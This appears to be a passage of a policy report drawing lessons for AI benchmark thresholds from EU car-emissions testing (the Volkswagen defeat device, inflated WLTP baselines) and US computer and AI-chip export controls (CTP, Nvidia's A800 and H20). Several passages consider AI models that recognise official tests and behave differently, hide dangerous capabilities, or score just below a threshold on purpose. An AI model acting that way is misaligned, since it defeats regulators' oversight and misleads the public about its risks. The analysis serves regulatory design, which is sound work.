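Official emissions fell by 51 g/km over the period, but emissions on the road fell by only 19.

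The timing of the gap's growth fits Goodhart's law. The EU adopted its first binding CO2 limits in 2009, with a target of 130 g/km for 2015. The gap grew by six percentage points in the six years to 2007 and by 24 in the next eight. It then levelled off, at a time when manufacturers had already met the 2015 target and the next one was not due until 2020. Tietge and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have other causes, including falling diesel sales and manufacturers running out of flexibilities in the laboratory test to exploit. They reject changes in driving habits as an explanation for the earlier growth, and cite an estimate that the test's tolerances and flexibilities account for more than half of the gap.

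### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen broke the law outright. Its case concerned nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems, rather than CO2. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

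Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the standard test would not have revealed it. The EPA and California's regulator then demanded an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

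On September 18 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars sold in the US since 2008. A second notice in November concerned larger diesel cars that emitted up to nine times the limit. The US case eventually covered about 590,000 cars. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

This was substitution, as when Meta entered a special version of its model on Chatbot Arena, but Volkswagen put both versions in one car. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for software that detects a test and changes how the car behaves. An AI model that recognised an official test and behaved differently could have the same effect, so regulators would need some tests that look like ordinary use and that developers can't predict.

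The deception lasted about seven years, partly because drivers couldn't notice it. Excess fuel use shows up in a driver's fuel bill, but excess nitrogen oxide emissions don't. Most customers would likewise not notice an AI model's hidden dangerous capabilities, because they never use them.

### A reason to do badly on the new test

The Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC in stages from September 2017. It covers 23 km, includes harder acceleration, accounts for each car's optional equipment and bans charging the battery beforehand. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020) found in *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* that, for 2018 cars with both NEDC and WLTP CO2 figures, the WLTP figure was on average 21% higher.

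The EU therefore had to convert its targets. The 2020 target stayed at 95 g/km on the NEDC. For 2021 to 2024, the law multiplied each manufacturer's old target by the ratio of that manufacturer's average WLTP emissions to its average NEDC emissions in 2020.

Suppose a manufacturer has an NEDC target of 95 g/km and exactly meets it, and its cars really average 114 on the WLTP. Its new target should be 114, but if it declares 120, its target becomes 120. The next year it can declare the true figure and be 6 g/km below its target without having improved its cars.

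The Commission had foreseen part of this problem. Requiring both tests for every car would have let manufacturers tune the car differently for each, so the Commission supplied a computer program that estimated the NEDC result from the WLTP one. About 10% of the vehicle families assessed with the program, chosen at random, also had to undergo a physical NEDC test. If any result was more than 4% above the declared figure, the manufacturer's whole fleet average went up. An AI regulator could similarly penalize a developer by correcting all its self-reported scores when random retests show that it has misreported some of them.

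But the WLTP rules barred manufacturers only from declaring less CO2 than they had measured, and set no upper limit on the declared figure. Dornoff and colleagues explain that regulators had seen no need for one, because manufacturers normally want low figures.

### What the Commission found in 2018

In July 2018 the Commission described the problem in a paper for EU lawmakers, which the campaign group Transport & Environment obtained. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had examined 114 sets of test data, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, an article by the BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing association. Declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% higher than measured values, and in some cases up to 13% higher. Under the NEDC, declared values had typically been about 4% lower than measured values.

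Some measured values were also too high. In detailed data on two vehicles, the Commission found that the WLTP tests had started with a discharged battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. The start-stop system was off, and the engine ran faster than the gear-change rules were meant to allow. The Commission estimated that these measures added about 5% to the measured values.

Manufacturers denied any trickery. Exaggerating their emissions didn't necessarily require collusion, because each company's targets for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own ratio, which gave it a reason to exaggerate whatever its competitors did. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* argues that they must have colluded, because many countries tax cars according to their CO2 emissions and a company that exaggerated alone would have put its customers at a disadvantage. But Dornoff and colleagues note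 that exaggerating had few drawbacks at the time, because the targets then in force and most advertising still used the NEDC, and buyers didn't know what a normal WLTP figure was.

### How an inflated baseline loosens a target

The Commission had proposed targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline. If cars emit 100 g/km, a 15% cut sets a target of 85. If manufacturers inflate the recorded baseline to 110, the same cut sets a target of 93.5, only 6.5% below actual emissions.

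Transport & Environment uses this example, and reaches 110 by adding the 5% from test set-up to the 4.5% from declarations. That is probably too pessimistic for the whole market, since the 5% came from only two vehicles. The declarations alone would still have weakened the target considerably:

| Exaggeration in the baseline | Real effect of a 15% cut | Real effect of a 30% cut | Real effect of a 55% cut |
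|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| 4.5% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 23.0% | 50.5% |

Exaggeration removes a larger share of a small cut than of a large one. At 10%, it removes more than half of a 15% cut but less than a tenth of a 55% cut.

### The correction

In December 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* changed the test conditions. Manufacturers had to keep the same fuel-saving technology running and use the same driving mode in both tests, and correct the results for changes in the battery's charge. For existing models still on sale in 2020, they had to show that earlier tests had met these conditions or, in most cases, repeat those tests. They also had to report both the measured and declared values for every new car registered in 2020.

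Parliament and the Council then closed the other loophole for the later targets. *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the baseline for 2025 onwards to be calculated from measured WLTP values. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) puts that baseline at 110.1 g/km, which gives a target of 93.6 g/km for 2025. The 2030 target is 49.5 g/km, after legislators raised the required cut to 55%.

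The targets for 2021 to 2024 still relied on declared values, because that formula was already law. Dornoff and colleagues wanted the EU to lower the target of any manufacturer that had deliberately inflated its ratio, but in 2020 the rules provided no way to do so. A law that updates its test should let the regulator correct a baseline after it has been set, at least where the regulator can show manipulation.

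The baseline formula also kept dividing by declared NEDC values, which could be up to 4% too low and so raise the result by up to about 4%. A reasonable defence is that manufacturers had long declared NEDC values below the measured ones, so the new target may have been about as strict as the old one was in practice.

### Checking the test against the road

The EU now has three checks outside the original laboratory test. Since September 2019, most new cars have had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides, which makes software that recognises a laboratory much less useful. National authorities must also test samples of cars already in use, compare their CO2 emissions with the official values and look for anything that artificially improves test results. The Commission accounts for any discrepancies when it calculates a manufacturer's average CO2 emissions.

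The third check is a device, required in every new car since 2021, that records fuel use and distance. Petrol cars registered that year emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than in the WLTP, and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Dornoff and colleagues had estimated a gap of 14% for 2018 cars. Their sample was small and came from drivers' logs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But exaggerated declarations in 2018 would also have made the gap look smaller, because they brought the official figures closer to real-world emissions. A regulator could easily have mistaken the manipulation for evidence that the new test was realistic.

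Monitoring alone doesn't fix a bad assumption. The official emissions figure for a plug-in hybrid depends on how much of the time the test assumes it runs on electricity. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road, against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The EU is due to correct the assumption in 2027, but carmakers want the correction cancelled. The Commission also has until December 31, 2026 to publish a method for using on-road data to adjust manufacturers' average emissions figures from 2030 onward.

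### Scores that set the next AI threshold

Companies have an incentive to game the measurements used to set the next threshold. Under a benchmark trigger, a developer would want a high score while the regulator was setting the threshold and a low one afterwards.

Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least 90% of the top score. A company's flagship leads with 80 points, so the threshold is 72, and the company's cheaper model is covered with 74. If the company trains the flagship for the test and raises its score to 84, the threshold rises to 75.6 and the cheaper model is no longer covered. The flagship was already covered, so its higher score brings the company no new duties and is good advertising. A regulator that looked only for suspiciously low scores would miss this.

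The same risk arises during a transition period, when the regulator uses results on both tests to set the equivalent threshold on the new test. Where possible, it should use older reference models that developers finished before they knew the results would count.

An important weakness in the comparison with cars is that capability, unlike CO2, has no agreed unit or meter. A given amount of fuel produces a nearly fixed amount of CO2, so a fuel meter can check any laboratory test. Records of ordinary use wouldn't be a reliable substitute for such a meter in AI, because a model could answer millions of everyday questions without anyone asking it to help with a weapon. An AI regulator would have to compare the official test with other tests, trials with people and reports of incidents, all of which are less exact than a fuel meter.

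## US export controls: a performance threshold revised for three decades

Since the early 1990s, the United States has used computer performance to decide which machines need an export licence. The purpose is to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The government raised the performance limit almost a thousandfold between 1994 and 2002, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. It now sets limits for AI chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them.

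### A figure calculated from the design

The Commerce Department began using a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in 1991, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. CTP is measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Nobody has to run a program to find a computer's CTP. An engineer works out from the design the highest rate at which each processor could carry out operations, and multiplies it by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each operation:

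Adjustment = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. A processor that can perform 900 million 32-bit operations per second therefore rates 600 MTOPS. The formula then combines the ratings of all the processors in the machine.

By 2000 an advisory committee of government and industry experts was instead considering a measured benchmark called Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of equations. The committee called it an accepted industry standard, but pointed out that the result would change with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the buyer will use. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers could get around any the government chose.

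A calculated figure avoids those problems, but CTP left out much of what determines a computer's speed, such as how quickly it retrieves data from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and company representatives found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They recommended re-evaluating any such measure every two years.

### From 195 to 190,000

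From 1996 the government sorted countries into tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the political argument was about sales to those countries. The table shows the limits above which exports to them needed a licence. For the years before 1996, it shows the general "supercomputer" threshold. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

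| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | First definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | A study found the machines too widely available to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Rapid technical change |
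| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Computers rated 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton favoured ending the controls, but the law required them |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | Replaced by a new measure | CTP was out of date |

The limit doubled about every ten months, on average, between 1994 and 2002. Without the increases, the law would have covered most new desktop computers by 2004. They rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer.

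Officials also had to keep track of every other rule that used the same unit. One rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress before certain sales. No controlled computer could qualify once the main control level had risen to 2,000, but the exemption stayed in the regulations until 2006. The 500 MTOPS level had been "repeatedly overlooked", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

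### The delay Congress added

In 1997 Congress slowed these changes. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above a set performance level to third-tier countries. If an agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days, a period that had been reduced to 60 days by 2006.

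The longer wait could make a new level obsolete before it took effect. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), President Clinton reported an increase from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS on August 30, 2000, but it did not apply until February 26, 2001. Until then, exporters still had to give notice of sales above 12,500, although the industry expected four-processor computers rated at about 24,000 in autumn 2000. By February, the separate licensing limit had already risen to 85,000.

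Each report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below the new limit.

The 2002 increase rested on a forecast that ten companies would soon be selling servers rated near 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one was doing so by May. The forecast came from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit, and the Commerce Department hadn't done a formal study to check it. Defense officials said the level was based on the market and what the government could control, rather than on the military uses of the machines.

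Those uses did not become less dangerous as computers spread. A 2001 report by the National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. A few months later, the licensing limit was 19 times that level.

The review law therefore delayed the changes without making officials justify them properly. In 2006 GAO found that the latest presidential report also fell short of the three requirements and closed its own earlier recommendation as not implemented.

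### Clusters and the replacement of CTP

Controls on single machines had another weakness, because a buyer could connect many unrestricted computers into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers.

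Clusters could not fully replace single high-performance computers, because they were harder to run than to build and some problems can't be divided among many machines. GAO therefore argued in 2002 that a higher limit would still help countries that had struggled to build their own clusters. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis had found that they did not match a single high-performance machine.

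Officials and industry experts agreed by 2000 that CTP needed replacing, but it was not replaced until April 2006. One obstacle was that Congress had written CTP into law, and the Commerce Secretary said in 2002 that replacing it would take a change in statute. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. The government eventually changed the formula by regulation, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted the new one in December 2005. The President reported to Congress in February 2006.

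The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, which matter most in scientific work. It multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A computer needed a licence if its APP exceeded 0.75 "weighted teraflops". A vector machine reached that threshold at 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

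Officials based the weights partly on Linpack results, but exporters didn't have to run the benchmark themselves. Anyone could apply the formula to a computer's design. The formula still didn't stop buyers from connecting unrestricted computers. It mainly moved the controls towards specialised machines that were harder to imitate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to convert smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations to the new unit. For each one, it found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS in one rule became 0.003 weighted teraflops, while a higher limit of 28,000 MTOPS in another became 0.002, probably because the two reference chips had different designs. A regulator could reverse the order of its thresholds in the same way if it converted them from one AI benchmark to another using a single model for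 each threshold.

The Bureau expected the new measure to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90 percent, which meant only six fewer over the next six months. Revision remained slow. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, but the President's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

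### The A800 and the AI chip rules

In October 2022 the Bureau set limits for individual AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

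The second condition partly addressed the problem of clusters, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a company could avoid it by altering whichever feature was cheaper to change. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing speed but a slower connection to other chips. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed.

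By Nvidia's published specifications, the A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800, but the chip needed no licence under the 2022 rule because its connection runs at only 400 gigabytes per second.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped connection speed from the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its "total processing performance" was at least 4,800. It also needed one at 1,600 or more if its performance density, the total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The density limit stops a company from selling several small, efficient chips that together do the work of a large one. The A800 is over both limits, because its total is still 4,992 and its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04.

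| Chip | Processing performance | Connection (GB/s) | Density | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also required companies to notify the government before exporting certain chips just below the main limit, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. This second category began at a total of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a density of 2.9 and a total of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold.

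The H20 calculated much more slowly than an H100 but read data from its memory faster. Memory speed matters when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. The rule had no limit on memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and that summer it began granting licences.

Ordinary products also reached the AI limits, as they had the CTP limits. The 2023 rule exempted some consumer chips, but the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a total of about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

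### The rules now in force

The government has since relaxed its treatment of some chips but still requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy followed President Trump's December 2025 announcement that the government would allow such sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

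The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a total processing performance of about 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the threshold just above a chip it had already decided to allow. This is similar to setting an AI benchmark threshold based on the score of a reference model.

Two conditions make the new threshold harder to exploit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. A company's exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, measured by total processing performance. A special version with no American buyers, such as the A800, therefore could not be exported to China under this policy.

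Companies can also get around a chip limit by using the chips in another country. Since November 2023, exporters have needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement remains in force, although the government stopped enforcing parts of a broader 2025 rule.

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau announced further restrictions on sales to overseas data centres and new licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes changes that concern buyers and destinations rather than chip performance. The Bureau issued the rule without prior public comment, using powers from a 2018 law. It can now act much faster than in 2000, but companies get less warning. Those with sales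 already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

### Ordinary models above a fixed threshold

A fixed benchmark threshold would have the same first problem as CTP, because small, cheap models eventually match the scores of today's leading models. But the case for raising it would be weaker than it was for computers. An export ban achieves little once a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere, whereas a duty to protect a model from theft or report serious incidents can still be useful when twenty companies have equally capable models. Such a duty loses much of its value only if anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. Before raising the threshold, a regulator should therefore have evidence that the danger has fallen, not just that equally capable models are widely available.

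Congress asked for evidence of this kind in 1997, but the new limits could take effect even when the reports were inadequate. A benchmark law could instead block an increase until an independent body confirmed that the agency had assessed the dangerous uses of systems between the old level and the new one. The agency could still replace a faulty test with one of equal difficulty without waiting for that review. Under CTP the reverse was true, since officials could keep raising the limit but took years to replace the measure itself.

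The experts GAO consulted in 2000 also suggested ways to update the limit automatically. One was to require licences for any computer powerful enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest. Another was to set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor and revise it every six months. Either would have kept ordinary products out of the controls, but a government official objected that the second method, which was based on sales, had nothing to do with national security. The same objection could be made to a benchmark threshold that rises with the best models.

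### Models just below the line

Developers would also have a reason to aim just below a published benchmark threshold, and they could aim more precisely if they could see the questions. With a public test and fixed settings, a developer could keep adjusting its model until it scored 59.9 percent against a threshold of 60. With 500 hidden questions, the score would depend partly on luck, so the developer would need a model with a true success rate of about 56 percent to be 95 percent sure of scoring below 60. That is a larger margin than Nvidia left with the H20.

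That margin is useful only if the lower score reflects a real loss of ability. The A800's slower connection made it less suitable for large clusters, so the 2022 rule had some effect even though Nvidia designed around it. A deliberately low test score may come without any loss of ability.

If a law covered only models that scored highly on both a biology test and a programming test, a developer could avoid it by doing badly on whichever test mattered less to its customers. The 2022 chip rule had this flaw, and so do the tiers in the EU proposal, where one low score can end the assessment. A law that covered models with a high score on either test would prevent this, although it would cover more harmless models.

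A notification zone below the threshold could also help. If the duties began at 60 percent, developers of models that scored between 50 and 60 percent could be required to notify the regulator and give it access for further tests. Some developers would aim for 49 percent, as Nvidia aimed below 2,400, but they would have to give up more performance to get there.

The regulator would also have to consider what users could add after the test. In 2000 a company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, which the buyer could fill with unrestricted chips. Some experts wanted to rate the machine as if all four slots were full. Similarly, users of an AI model tested without tools can add tools themselves or run many copies that divide up a task. A developer could run the official test honestly, score below the threshold, and still release a model that customers could easily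 push above it.
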